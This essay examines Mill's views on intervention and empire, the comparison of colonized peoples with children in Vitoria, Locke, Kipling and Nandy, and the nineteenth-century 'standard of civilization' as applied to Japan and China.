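The reasons lead to different conclusions. If struggle only reveals a people's fitness for freedom, an outsider with other good evidence of it, such as a long record of elected town councils, could help without doing harm, but if struggle creates that fitness, help deprives the people of the training they need. Mill knew the objection that nobody learns the habits of a free citizen under tyranny, so a people must be free before it can become fit for freedom. He said this would settle the question if intervention really gave a people freedom, but he denied that it did.

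His exceptions mostly concern cases where outsiders have already interfered or where a free country is in danger.

| Situation among civilized nations | Mill's answer |
|---|---|
| One nation wants to annex another | Only if the people of the other choose it spontaneously |
| A government wants foreign help to keep its own people down | No, since a government that needs such help ought not to exist |
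| A people rises against its native rulers | Moral support, but as a general rule no troops |
| A civil war drags on with no end in sight | Neighbouring powers may demand a fair compromise |
| A people fights foreign rulers, or a native tyrant whom foreign troops support | Outsiders may help, if it is prudent |
| A coalition of despots threatens to attack a free country | The free country should treat popular parties abroad as its allies |
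| A free country has defeated a despot in a defensive war | It may refuse to make peace with him if his rule remains a threat |

Mill applied these rules to Hungary. In 1849 the Hungarians were fighting Austrian rule, and Mill thought they were likely to win until the Russian tsar sent an army to help Austria. He doubted that England would have been right to join the Hungarians at the start, although he granted that Austrian rule was "in some sense a foreign yoke". Once Russia stepped in, he thought England could honourably have threatened to fight on the Hungarian side, since the Hungarians had shown their fitness and lost only because a stronger outsider joined their enemy.

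Mill also limited what self-defence could justify, in a part of the essay that later readers have often skipped. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, opposed the building of the Suez Canal. Mill granted for the sake of argument that the canal would make it easier for foreign navies to reach India. He still wrote that no morality allows a nation to keep a great benefit from the rest of mankind because it might one day inconvenience that nation. He thought other nations would be entitled to unite against any country that acted on that principle.

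### Why he denied "barbarians" the rights of nations

Mill extended none of these protections to peoples he considered barbarous. He gave two main reasons in a passage later published separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*. The first was that rules between nations depend on reciprocity, and barbarians "cannot be depended on for observing any rules". The second was that independence, which helps an advanced people develop, generally holds a barbarous people back. He asked whether Gaul and Spain would have been better off if they had never belonged to the Roman Empire.

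Mill's first ground, that "barbarians" cannot be relied on to reciprocate, is a factual claim, and the history of India is evidence against it. The East India Company signed treaties with Indian princes for decades and relied on those treaties for territory, money and troops. As for Mill's Roman example, even if the descendants of the Gauls gained from Roman rule, it doesn't follow that Caesar had a right to invade, any more than a stolen child's good education would justify the kidnapping.

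Mill wrote that "the universal rules of morality between man and man" still bound a civilized government in dealing with peoples he called barbarians, so a general could commit a crime against them even if he could not violate their national independence. Mill acted on a similar principle after Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, brutally suppressed an uprising there in 1865. Chiu and Taylor note that Mill led a group in Parliament that called for Eyre's trial.

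Mill drew the line between barbarous and civilized peoples loosely, though much of his argument depended on it. According to Chiu and Taylor, he defined barbarism in an early essay by a scattered population that lives by hunting and gathering and cannot cooperate. India, which had cities, banks and law courts, did not fit this definition. Sánchez-Mejía finds that Mill did not always separate savages from barbarians and never clearly defined national character, the idea he used to explain why some peoples advanced and others did not.

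Mill did not use race to decide which peoples could be ruled by others. Sánchez-Mejía points out that he put Spain and Ireland among the less civilized countries, and that James Hunt, the founder of the Anthropological Society of London, attacked him for refusing to explain human differences by race. As evidence that Spain was less civilized, Mill cited the inability of its generals and politicians to act together against Napoleon, but he did not suggest that Britain should therefore govern it.

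### The annexation of Awadh

Mill's main example of justified annexation was Awadh, a large kingdom in northern India that the British spelled "Oude". The East India Company took it over in 1856, and Mill knew that many people in England thought this a crime. He began his defence by admitting that the Company had helped cause the misgovernment it then cited to justify the takeover.

Mill explained that the Company had broken the military power of the Indian states to make its own territory safe. Their rulers depended on armies, so the Company offered them its own troops to protect them against invaders and rebels. But only the fear of invasion and rebellion had kept such rulers in check. Without it, they either robbed their subjects or let the country fall into the hands of armed gangs. The Company was responsible for the result, and in Awadh the ruler had also promised by treaty to govern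 by British advice. For more than fifty years, Mill wrote, British officials complained and threatened but did nothing. He called the annexation a "criminally tardy discharge of an imperative duty".

Mill was right that a power which keeps a bad ruler on his throne shares the blame for what the ruler does. However, the Company could also have stopped sharing the blame by withdrawing its troops. Later in the same essay, Mill wrote that a government which needs foreign support to control its own citizens ought not to exist. That principle would have left the king of Awadh to face his subjects without British support. Mill would probably have answered that withdrawal would have led to more anarchy. But William Sleeman, the British resident at the court of Awadh, opposed annexation even though his own reports supplied much of the evidence of misrule.

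The case for incapacity is weaker still. The abuses Mill described were evidence against the king but showed little about whether the people of Awadh could have governed themselves. The people could hardly have overthrown him while the Company's army supported him. Mill's appeal to the treaty also fits badly with his general view, because punishing a ruler for breaking a promise makes no sense if his people are incapable of observing rules.

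### Whether the argument for self-help tells against British rule in India

Mill's answer to the charge of inconsistency is that his argument for self-help concerns popular institutions, which a despot over barbarians does not try to provide. The despot teaches the obedience and steady work that people need to organize a fight for liberty, so despotism comes first and makes that fight possible. Chiu and Taylor explain that even when the despot later encourages resistance to tyranny, he means resistance to local oppressors.

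This explains how the despotism begins, but its end is harder to explain. If the British gave India a parliament, Indians would receive their freedom from others, and Mill had said that such freedom does not last. If Indians had to struggle for it, their struggle would be against the British. A colonial government that took Mill's argument seriously would therefore have to treat organized opposition as a sign that its work was succeeding.

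Mill reasoned the same way about Canada. In the chapter on dependencies, he compared Britain to a badly brought-up elder brother who goes on bullying the younger ones out of habit until one of them resists, "though with unequal strength". The Canadian rebellions of 1837 and 1838 failed militarily, but he thought they had taught Britain to stop meddling.

A much larger rebellion broke out in northern India in 1857. Soldiers, landholders and peasants fought the British for more than a year, and one of the main centres was Awadh, which the British had annexed in 1856. The rebels certainly braved danger, and their defeat does not count against them, since Mill said that even the people most capable of freedom may lose to a stronger foreign power.

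A defender of Mill could reply that the rebels were not fighting for free institutions. In Delhi they rallied to the Mughal emperor, and in Awadh they put a young son of the deposed king on the throne. Mill insisted in "The Contest in America" (1862), an essay against the slaveholding South, that rebels must show a real grievance and not merely take up arms. The reply has some force, since the rebellion of 1857 does not prove that northern India was ready for an elected parliament. But the rebellion counts against the claim that its people were too passive or too divided to act together, and the loss of their own government was a real grievance.

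Mill's remark that outsiders can seldom be confident of doing good also counts against ruling India, because he thought foreigners were especially likely to misjudge it. He wrote that they do not feel with the people, have to learn slowly what a native knows as if by instinct, and tend to trust whoever is most servile. If ignorance is a reason not to send an army to help Hungarian liberals, it is a stronger reason not to govern Bengal for decades.

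The argument for self-help is compatible with some foreign rule over a people with no common government. But it counts against ruling people who are organizing to end that rule, and against letting the ruler decide whether they are ready to govern themselves. India in Mill's time had a long history of common governments, and he left the British to judge whether it was ready.

### How scholars have read him

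Mill's harshest recent critics fault his view of progress. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), as Chiu and Taylor summarize it, Uday Mehta argues that Mill put progress above consent and so could overlook the exploitation carried out in the name of improvement. On this reading, Mill lost sight of individual Indians and based their rights on the supposed history of their civilization. Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), adds that Mill relied on a crude contrast between the civilized and the barbarous and avoided asking whether colonial rule is inherently prone to abuse.

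Chiu and Taylor wrote partly to correct this picture. They show that *Considerations* contains a sequence of stages, each with its own virtues and institutions, so Pitts goes too far if she denies that Mill had any theory of how societies develop. They say they are defending the coherence and moral seriousness of his view, not colonialism itself. But a theory of stages doesn't resolve the question about abuse, or their own question about why a despot would work towards his own removal.

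In *Tolerant Imperialism* (2006), Mark Tunick defends Mill on different grounds. He argues that Mill did not want to force Indians to become like Europeans. Mill supported British interference to protect legal rights, toleration and a commercial economy, but was otherwise willing to respect Indian customs. On this reading, British rule would be less intrusive than Mehta's critique suggests, although tolerating Indians' customs would not in itself give them a share in their government.

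Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, distinguish empire, a form of political order, from imperialism, or aggressive expansion. They argue that Mill allowed a civilized state to govern a less civilized people to prepare it for democracy, but not to attack that people in order to start governing it. If conquest benefited a people, as Rome's might have benefited Gaul, the benefit made the conqueror's wrong less bad but gave him no right to conquer.

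Beaumont and Li have some good evidence. When Mill discussed Mormon polygamy in *On Liberty*, he denied that "any community has a right to force another to be civilized". In the essay on non-intervention, he described British expansion in India as a search for security, in which a civilized government with barbarous neighbours eventually finds itself "obliged to conquer them". Beaumont and Li can even account for Awadh, because Mill regarded some Indian dynasties as foreign to the people they ruled and so could see British action against an abusive one as defending a people against outsiders. The paternalist argument would then be needed only to justify keeping the territory afterwards.

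Their distinction may do little to restrain an actual empire. By their own account, Mill thought civilized states could rightly trade with distant uncivilized peoples, even though such contact made war more likely, and he thought a conquest was easier to justify if it began as a response to attack. A trading company could move into a region, meet resistance, call it aggression and conquer the region without doing what Mill prohibited. Kant described much the same pattern when he complained about European trading posts in India.

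Inder Marwah questions whether Mill divided peoples into Europeans and everyone else. According to Lederman (2021), in *Representative Democracy and Colonial Inspirations*, Marwah's *Liberalism, Diversity and Domination* (2019) argues that Mill judged peoples by their democratic capacity, meaning how far they had learned to care about public affairs. The English poor could lack this capacity as much as colonial subjects did. Mill could therefore find elements of civilization in peoples he considered barbarous, and the reverse.

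Lederman agrees that the line divided people within England but thinks Marwah makes it sound too gentle. He argues that Mill thought the capacity for democracy depended heavily on education and reason, and saw many English workers as half barbarous. In a letter of 1829, Mill described millions of his countrymen as living in "brutal ignorance". Lederman concludes that Mill designed representative government for a mixed society, in which voters would choose an educated elite and leave most decisions to it.

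This makes Mill's treatment of India harder to defend. He responded to ignorance in England by proposing schools and extra votes for the educated, and he expected ordinary citizens to learn from taking part in public life. If England could have a parliament while he considered millions of its people barely civilized, the ignorance of most Indians did not by itself rule out an elected council in Calcutta with a limited electorate. Mill would have needed to show that India also lacked an educated minority to lead, or that other Indians would not have followed it.

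### Walzer's use of the argument and Doyle's reply

Mill's essay owes much of its present reputation to the American political theorist Michael Walzer, who drew on it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence*, Beaumont says that Walzer used the essay very selectively, setting aside the first half as a local debate about British foreign policy and keeping only Mill's principles on intervention to protect others. Walzer (2007) recalled that the essay had been a favourite text of the movement against the Vietnam War. He also thought that neither the right nor the left had been consistent about intervention, since the right had wanted to roll back Soviet tyranny in Europe and many on the left would probably have supported an invasion to end apartheid in South Africa.

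Walzer agreed with Mill that foreigners cannot make a people free, but he applied the principle to political communities in general, with no separate rule for barbarians. He allowed intervention to help a people fighting to separate from a larger state, to counter another power's intervention, and to stop massacre or enslavement. Mill made no general exception for massacre, though he did let neighbouring powers halt a civil war that one side could win only by extreme cruelty.

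Walzer also recast the argument as one about rights, whereas Mill had mainly predicted that freedom brought from outside would not last. For Walzer, a people has a right to settle its own form of government, and foreigners who impose one violate that right even if their institutions are better. A people has this right whether or not it succeeds in winning its freedom.

In *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009), the political scientist Michael Doyle concluded that the argument for intervention should extend beyond Walzer's three kinds of case. He thought its supporters could draw on Mill for this, but needed more convincing criteria for judging when an intervention is likely to do more good than harm.

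Mill was less fatalistic than his essay on non-intervention suggests. Stephen Holmes (2007), in *Making Sense of Liberal Imperialism*, points to Mill's claim in *Considerations* that people find it easier to do what they are used to but "also learn to do things new to them". Holmes compares democracy to a tree that has never grown in a region but might survive if someone planted it there. Writing after the American invasion of Iraq, he considered the invasion a bad experiment but not proof that foreigners can never help establish a democracy.

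If Mill's rule is a prediction, evidence can overturn it, and those who favour intervention usually cite the democracies that lasted in West Germany and Japan after the Allied occupations. These cases do not refute Walzer's argument, because a people keeps its right to self-government even if someone else would govern it well. Likewise, a defender of British rule in India could try to justify it on Doyle's approach by showing that it did more good than harm, but showing this would not be enough on Walzer's.

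## The comparison of colonized peoples with children

Mill excluded "barbarians" from his principle of liberty along with children, and he described societies he considered backward as being in their "nonage", a legal word for the years before adulthood. Defenders of conquest had used the comparison for centuries to answer people who objected to foreign rule. Nobody thinks a parent wrongs a three-year-old by putting her to bed against her will, and if a people is like a child, its refusal to be ruled counts for little too.

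### Vitoria on guardianship over American Indians

The theologian Vitoria examined the comparison with children in *The First Relectio*, a 1539 lecture in which he asked by what right Spain had come to rule the peoples of the Americas. He said that the reports of massacres, plunder and deposed princes were reason enough to doubt that Spain had acted justly.

One argument for Spain's right to take the Indians' possessions drew on Aristotle, who held that some people are slaves by nature because they lack the reason to govern themselves. According to this argument, the Indians were such people, and slaves can own nothing. Vitoria replied that even a boy too young to reason can own property, because he can be wronged. A guardian does not own his ward's property, so even if the Indians had been like children, that would have given Spaniards no title to their land or gold.

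He also denied that the Indians lacked reason, pointing to their orderly governments, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade. If they seemed stupid to Spaniards, he mostly blamed their upbringing, and he added that many peasants in Spain were little better.

Near the end of the lecture, Vitoria said of guardianship, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it". He imagined a disaster that killed everyone in the Indies except the children. The Spanish crown could rightly govern those children until they grew up. On this reasoning, it could also have governed their parents if they had been no more capable than the children. He added that the crown would have to govern for the Indians' benefit and not merely for Spanish profit, because he saw profit as the danger to Spanish souls.

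To state this case, he described the Indians as having no proper laws or magistrates, though he had earlier credited them with both. He was partly arguing from the supposition that they were as dull as people who had been among them reported. Many of those witnesses were conquerors and settlers who stood to gain from such reports. But a few lines later he dropped the supposition and wrote flatly that all these peoples were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense.

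Vitoria ended by asking what would follow if Spain had no right to rule. He thought Spain could keep its trade, since the Portuguese traded profitably with similar peoples without subjecting them. That counts against the claim that Spanish rule was necessary. But he also held that the king could not now lawfully withdraw altogether, because so many Indians had become Christians. Spain's presence had created a reason to stay that would remain however capable the Indians became.

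### Locke on why parents may rule children

The English philosopher John Locke gave the standard liberal account of parental power in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was answering Sir Robert Filmer, who had derived the absolute power of kings from the authority of fathers. Locke therefore had to explain what gives parents their authority and why a king's is different.

Locke wrote that children are not born in a state of equality, "though they are born to it". He held that parents have power over a child because they have a duty to look after him until he can reason for himself. The power depends on caring for the child, so a father who abandons his son loses it and a foster-father who takes the boy in acquires it. It never extends to the child's life, or to property he has earned or been given by someone else.

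Locke held that parental power ends when the child can understand the law he lives under, which English law presumed at twenty-one. The child does not have to be wise, or as wise as his father. Locke wrote of this capacity, "If this made the father free, it shall make the son free too." He was discussing families, but if the same rule applied to nations, England could not demand more of Indians than it had demanded of Englishmen.

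Locke also argued that grown children must honour their parents for life, and owe them more if the parents took more trouble raising them, but that gratitude gives nobody a right to make laws for the person who owes it. By this reasoning, an Indian farmer who was grateful for a British canal would have owed the government thanks and perhaps a water charge, but not obedience.

Later in the book Locke suggested that the great mistakes of his time about government came from confusing parental with political power. A governor who claimed to rule Bengal as a father would have been repeating Filmer's mistake. The governor's best reply is that Locke also left some adults under permanent guardianship because a mental defect kept them from ever understanding the law. But then he would have to show that a whole nation had such a defect, which is much harder to believe than that it was young.

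### Kipling and the child who does not grow up

By the end of the nineteenth century, imperialists commonly compared colonized peoples with children. Rudyard Kipling, an English writer born in Bombay, did so in *The White Man's Burden* (1899), a poem urging the United States to govern the Philippines. He sent it to his friend Theodore Roosevelt, the newly elected governor of New York, in November 1898. *McClure's Magazine* published it the following February, as American troops went to war with Filipinos who wanted independence.

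In *The White Man's Burden*, Kipling described colonized peoples as "Half devil and half child". In his account, the rulers must give them food and medicine because they are like children, and must also fight "savage wars of peace" because they are like devils. Like Vitoria, Kipling told the rulers to work for the benefit of the ruled. But the ruled never come of age in the poem. Kipling told only the Americans to "Have done with childish days", and he warned them that the laziness and folly of the ruled would ruin the goal just as it came near.

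He also warned the rulers to expect blame and hatred from those they helped. An official who believed this could treat every complaint as ingratitude and never learn from his subjects that he was governing badly.

Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and politician in southern Africa, argued that "the native" should be treated as a child and denied the vote, as Mills and LeFrançois (2018) quote in *Child as Metaphor*. They also cite Nelson Mandela, who recalled that South African prisons made black men wear shorts because the authorities regarded African men as "boys". Mills and LeFrançois note that colonial writers often portrayed the colonized as permanently childlike. This portrayal abandons what made the comparison attractive to liberals, since parents are supposed to prepare their children for independence.

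### How far the likeness holds

The argument is that adults may govern children without their consent for the children's own good, that a backward people resembles a child in the respects that make this right, and that an advanced people may therefore govern a backward one. Such a people and a child need not be alike in every way, but they must be alike in whatever explains why we let parents rule.

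One difference between children and colonized peoples is that we know how children develop. Billions have grown up on roughly the same timetable, and most do so even under mediocre parents. Nobody has watched nations mature in this way. States form, split, decline and recover, and James Mill's single ladder of civilization was a theory about this history that his own editor disputed. The people whom a colonial governor ruled were also already adults, who had raised families and run farms before he arrived. Many had sat in judgment on their neighbours.

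Affection also distinguishes parents from colonial governments. Locke saw little risk that parents would be too severe, because God had given them a tenderness for their offspring. Some colonial officials did become attached to the people they governed, and a few devoted their lives to them, but a foreign government as a whole has no such tenderness. Tocqueville reported that in Algeria the French took over the endowments that paid for Muslim schools. This was ordinary colonial finance, though it would be a scandal if parents took the money for their own children's schooling.

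The law also fixes an age of majority. Twenty-one was arbitrary, since some people are more sensible at seventeen than others are at forty, but a fixed age has the merit that parents cannot change it. Nor does the law require an examination, which many adults would fail. Nations have no age of majority, so someone has to judge when they are ready to govern themselves. In a colony, this was usually the colonial power, which would have to leave if it judged the colony ready.

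Courts can take a child away from a cruel guardian because both live under the same law. Locke noted that the law supplied a guardian when a father died without naming one. In Mill's day, no court above both Britain and India could give India a different guardian. The League of Nations Covenant (1919) later provided for "tutelage" over some territories and a commission to examine the guardians' reports, but examining reports is a much weaker check than the power to remove a guardian.

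The most important difference is that a child is one person, who both endures the lessons and later benefits from them. A girl who has to learn arithmetic at eight can keep accounts at thirty. Colonial rule that lasts a century burdens people who will die before the promised benefits arrive. That may sometimes be defensible, as a war or a dam may be, but it sacrifices some people for others, and nobody can justify it as being for the good of the people sacrificed.

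Colonized peoples included adults who were responsible for children of their own. In 1949 officials in Sudan, a part of French West Africa that is now Mali, asked for censorship of foreign films that they thought were corrupting their young, and Senegalese officials made the same request. According to Mills and LeFrançois, who draw on the historian Odile Goerg, the request reinforced the colonial belief that Africans were impressionable and needed protection. But the officials were acting as adults responsible for children, as censors in France did.

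None of these similarities holds for a nation of adults with its own institutions. A child's incapacity shows only that someone should look after her, not who should do it or with what powers. We let parents do it largely because they feel affection for her, their authority ends when she grows up, and a court can intervene. These conditions therefore help justify the parents' authority, though a defender of empire could argue that only incapacity matters and the rest concerns the quality of the care. A stranger who found a lost child would have a duty to help her but would not acquire the right to raise her.

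### Dropping childhood and speaking of missing institutions

The better argument for imperial rule grants that colonized people are reasonable adults, not children, but claims that they lack something particular, such as courts that enforce contracts, a treasury that keeps accounts, or a habit of settling disputes without arms. Foreign rulers would supply what is missing and then leave. Mill already argues this way in much of *Considerations*.

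This version is easier to test, because an observer can check whether courts exist. It also allows for a gap that the ruled did not cause. For example, a country may lose its officials in a war and have nobody left who can run the ports.

Its defender must still show that the institution is missing, and that the foreigners did not destroy it themselves, as the French destroyed the land registers in Algiers. He must also show that supplying it requires foreign rule. People who lack a skill usually hire someone who has it, and a surgeon who knows far more than her patient still needs his permission to operate. Similarly, a missing treasury is a reason to offer accountants, and Japan's government employed foreign experts without making any of them its ruler.

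The ruler's powers would also have to match what the ruled people lack. A shortage of trained judges does not justify control of the newspapers. Without some limit on what counts as a lesson, the argument permits almost anything. Chiu and Taylor report that Mill thought obedience and steady work so important at the lowest stage of society that even personal slavery might be justified to teach them.

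It remains unclear whether people can learn to govern from rulers who govern for them. In Mill's account of the step from personal command to the rule of law, Chiu and Taylor find only one concrete example, the Jesuit missions of Paraguay, where priests organized the work of Guaraní converts. Elsewhere Mill dismissed that kind of system as "almost too chimerical to be reasoned against". The missions declined after Spain expelled the Jesuits in 1767. Later mismanagement and raids contributed much to the decline, so the case proves little alone, but it counts somewhat against the idea that people learn self-government under close direction.

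The repair also removes the defender of empire's justification for ignoring the people's refusal, which was that they were like children. Once he admits that they are competent adults with too few judges, he needs their consent or a substitute for it.

### Nandy on childhood and colonialism

Dropping the word "child" may not remove the comparison. In *The Intimate Enemy* (1983), the Indian political psychologist Ashis Nandy argued that the modern European idea of childhood and the European idea of the colonized developed together and shaped each other. The book's first essay deals with sex, age and ideology in British India.

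On his account, Europeans had come to see childhood as an imperfect version of adulthood that had to be corrected and outgrown. The ideal adult was rational, self-controlled and masculine. Colonizers ranked whole cultures by this ideal, so a people who valued other things seemed immature. The comparison also changed how Europeans saw children, who could now appear as small savages for adults to civilize. Late nineteenth-century child psychologists gave the idea a scientific form by claiming that each child repeats mankind's development from "primitive" to "civilized" thinking.

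Nandy distinguished two descriptions of the colonized that Kipling's line combines. The British were to reform the "childlike" Indian, who was innocent and willing to learn, and repress the "childish" Indian, who was ungrateful and violent. An administrator who used both descriptions could fit any behaviour into the comparison, since Indians who cooperated were good children who needed more teaching and those who rebelled were bad children who needed firmer discipline.

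He thought the comparison also harmed the colonizers, and took Kipling as his example. Kipling spent his first years happily in India, cared for by Indian servants, until his parents sent him to board at Southsea in England, where he was lonely and humiliated. According to the account of this argument in *The self under domination* (Rabello de Castro, 2018), Kipling might have come to sympathize with others who suffered under arbitrary power, but he identified with the powerful instead and walled off the part of himself that had been a dependent child. This is a speculative reading of one man's mind, and it cannot establish what most colonial officials felt.

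Modern ideas of childhood cannot be the origin of the comparison between colonized peoples and children, because Vitoria, building on Aristotle, compared the Indians of the Americas with children long before the British ruled India. The political theorist Toby Rollo, whom Mills and LeFrançois discuss, goes further than Nandy and holds that European justifications of empire had to depict indigenous peoples as children. Tocqueville is a counterexample to Rollo's claim, since he defended the conquest of Algeria on grounds of national greatness.

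Nandy's argument weakens one kind of evidence for the comparison, although a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Writers on empire cited child development as a model for the progress of nations, and writers on children did the reverse. If each borrowed from the other, their agreement does not support the comparison.

### What the law asks of a guardian

Courts sometimes put one adult in charge of another's affairs, for instance after a severe brain injury, but they don't rely on the guardian's good character. The rules differ between countries, but the following safeguards are common, and a reader can use them to judge any nation's or organization's claim to be a guardian.

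- An independent finding of incapacity. The person who wants the power has to bring evidence before a judge, and the proposed ward or someone acting for him may dispute it. For a nation, ask who found the people incapable, whether the finders gained by it, and who spoke for the other side. Vitoria held that anyone in doubt about whether an act was lawful sinned if he relied on his own judgment, although the advisers he had in mind were all on the Spanish side of the ocean.
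- Limited powers. A guardian appointed to manage a man's money does not thereby get to choose his religion or his friends. Ask whether the ruler took only the powers that the alleged incapacity called for.
- No self-dealing. The guardian may not buy the ward's house cheaply or lend himself the ward's savings. Ask who received the land, the contracts and the senior salaries.
- Review by someone who can remove the guardian. He must account for what he has spent, and the ward can complain. Ask where the people could take a complaint, whether the body that heard it could dismiss the ruler, and whether it ever did.
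- An end that the guardian does not control. A child's guardian loses his power on a birthday that everyone knew from the start, and an adult's guardian when a court finds that the ward has recovered. Ask who had the power to change the date or the test for self-rule.

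## Who decides which nations are fit, from the standard of civilization to access to AI chips

In the nineteenth century, the foreign ministries of Europe and the United States sorted nations into the capable and the incapable, using a test that historians call the standard of civilization. Professors of international law wrote the test, and no judge took part in applying it. States that met the standard dealt with one another as legal equals. A state that failed might stay independent but lose control of its tariffs and of the foreigners in its territory.

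The usual penalty was extraterritoriality, the exemption of foreigners from local courts. Under such a treaty, a British sailor who stabbed a man in Yokohama would be tried by a British consul, not a Japanese judge.

### The lawyers' tests

James Lorimer, a professor at Edinburgh, gave the most explicit ranking in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883–84). He divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage. He gave full political recognition to the civilized, meaning the states of Europe, the parts of their colonies that Europeans had settled, and the independent states of the Americas. Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan received partial recognition. Everyone else received only "natural or mere human recognition", which he thought included a right to guardianship.

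Lorimer accepted that a country's status could rise, and wrote that if Japan kept up its progress for another twenty years, the powers might have to decide whether it deserved full recognition. He was much less hopeful about the Turks, whom he thought probably incapable as a race of constitutional government. He considered it a mistake that the European powers had formally admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law of Europe in 1856.

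John Westlake, who taught at Cambridge, offered a more practical test in *Chapters on the Principles of International Law* (1894). He asked whether a local government could protect Europeans in the complicated life they were used to at home, prevent European powers from fighting over the territory, and keep the inhabitants at least as secure as before. If the inhabitants could not provide such a government, Europeans would have to. He applied the test mainly to Africa and the Americas. He accepted that the Asian empires had a civilization of their own, but thought it so different from Europe's that Europeans there needed their own consuls.

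The first two parts of Westlake's test concern problems that Europeans brought. An African kingdom might have settled disputes and collected taxes for centuries and still fail the test because it had never had to enforce a British mining contract. Failing showed that it could not yet serve the newcomers, but did not show that it was unable to govern its own people.

The political scientist Gerrit Gong later reconstructed the standard from treaties, legal writing and diplomatic practice. In *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* (1984), he found that a civilized state had to do five things:

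- protect life, property and freedom of travel, trade and religion, especially for foreigners;
- run an organized bureaucracy and be able to defend itself;
- follow international law, including the laws of war, and maintain courts and published laws that treated foreigners and natives fairly;
- keep up permanent diplomatic relations;
- conform broadly to the customs of civilized society, which ruled out practices such as polygamy and slavery.

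A government could meet most of these requirements by passing laws and training officials. The last requirement had no fixed content, because the existing members decided which customs were acceptable, and they did not hold one another to it. Lorimer published his ranking before Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, yet he put Brazil in the highest group.

### Japan from 1858 to 1899

In July 1858 the American consul Townsend Harris obtained a commercial treaty from Japan's military government, the shogunate. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France obtained similar treaties within months. Japan opened several ports and accepted tariffs it could not change on its own. Americans accused of crimes against Japanese would be tried in American consular courts, but Japanese in the United States got no such privilege.

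Foreigners had some reason to fear Japanese courts. Judges could order suspects tortured to obtain confessions, and the shogunate kept its main criminal code secret from the public. At first, exempting foreigners from these courts also suited Japanese officials, who did not want to police foreign sailors.

Consular courts suited the Japanese less as they saw how the courts worked. In October 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The captain and most of his European crew escaped in the boats, and all twenty-five Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular inquiry at Kobe cleared the captain. A British court in Yokohama convicted him only after a public outcry, and sentenced him to three months in prison.

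By then Japan had a new government, which came to power in 1868 and made revising the treaties a main aim of its foreign policy. It abolished judicial torture in 1879 and brought in a penal code in 1882, drafted largely by the French jurist Gustave Boissonade. A constitution followed in 1889. The treaty powers wanted foreign judges to sit in Japanese courts in cases involving foreigners. Foreign Minister Inoue Kaoru accepted this and had to resign in 1887 when the terms became known. His successor, Ōkuma Shigenobu, negotiated a milder version and lost a leg in 1889 when a nationalist threw a bomb at him.

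Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan, without requiring foreign judges. The treaty would not take effect for at least five years, and Japan promised to have its new legal codes in force first. Extraterritoriality ended in the summer of 1899, forty-one years after the Harris treaty. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911.

The writer Okakura Kakuzō thought the powers had rewarded Japan for waging war rather than for reforming its laws. In *The Book of Tea* (1906) he wrote that Westerners had called Japan barbarous while it practised "the gentle arts of peace", and civilized once it began killing on Manchurian battlefields. The dates count partly against him, because Britain signed its treaty shortly before Japan went to war with China. But obeying the laws of war was part of the standard, and it evidently mattered less when the victims were Chinese.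 After Japanese troops massacred Chinese civilians and prisoners at Port Arthur in November 1894, the other powers still completed their own treaties with Japan.

Japan imposed extraterritoriality on Korea in 1876 and secured the same privilege in China in 1896, so it did not object to the practice in general.

### China's hundred years

China conceded extraterritoriality to Britain in 1843, after losing the First Opium War. In a treaty of 1902, Britain promised to give it up once it was satisfied with the state of Chinese law, the way China administered it, and "other considerations". China could act on the first two conditions, but the third let Britain refuse for any reason.

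Chinese reformers tried to meet the standard, abolishing execution by slicing in 1905 and setting up a supreme court the following year. In 1926 a commission of China and twelve foreign powers inspected the results and recommended further reforms before any power gave up its citizens' exemption from Chinese courts. Its criticism had a basis, since rival generals then controlled much of China and often overrode the courts. The Nationalist government, which soon replaced the generals in most of the country, enacted a full civil code between 1929 and 1931, but Britain and the United States still kept their own courts in China.

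Britain and the United States gave up their extraterritorial rights in China in January 1943. China was by then their ally against Japan, whose army held Shanghai and most of the other ports where the foreign courts had sat. Chinese justice had hardly improved during the invasion. Germany had lost its privileges after its defeat in the First World War, and the Soviet Union renounced Russia's in 1924. The needs and fortunes of each foreign power explain these dates much better than China's legal progress does.

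In both countries, the foreign governments that judged whether the standard had been met represented the people who gained when it had not. Foreign merchants paid low tariffs, fixed by treaty at around five per cent, and could count on judges of their own nationality. In China many of them also escaped local taxes. Consuls ran their own courts, and reporting that the local courts were ready meant recommending that theirs be abolished.

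### Whether the standard kept outsiders out or let them in

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie treats the standard as one instance of a much older habit he calls the "dynamic of difference", in which lawyers first identify a gap between a civilized and an uncivilized people and then devise ways of closing it. He begins with Vitoria, who defended American Indians as rational. In Anghie's view, that defence also bound them to a supposedly universal law of travel and trade that Spain could enforce by war. Anghie points out that nineteenth-century lawyers who denied that African and Asian rulers were full sovereigns still accepted their signatures on treaties that gave sovereignty away.

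Japan is hard to explain if Anghie means that the gap could never close. Ntina Tzouvala explains it more easily in *Capitalism as Civilisation* (2020), where she finds two lines of argument in the standard. Under what she calls the logic of improvement, a people could earn equal rights by remaking its state to suit a capitalist economy, with secure property and enforceable contracts, while under the logic of biology some peoples would never qualify. Lawyers switched between the two as they needed, much as Lorimer did with Japan and Turkey. Japan had met the terms of improvement by 1899 but still faced the logic of biology. At the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, it failed to get a racial equality clause into the League of Nations Covenant, although most of those voting supported it.

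The standard's defenders reply that it was better than the likely alternative, force without rules. Because its requirements were stated, outsiders could meet them and complain when members broke them. Arnulf Becker Lorca shows in *Mestizo International Law* (2014) that lawyers from Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Latin America mastered European international law and used it to claim equality. Japan attached legal advisers to its forces in the war of 1894–95. One of them, Takahashi Sakuyé, published an English account of how Japan had followed the laws of naval war, with an introduction by Westlake himself. Some reforms were also good in themselves, such as the end of torture, which benefited Japanese defendants more than foreign merchants.

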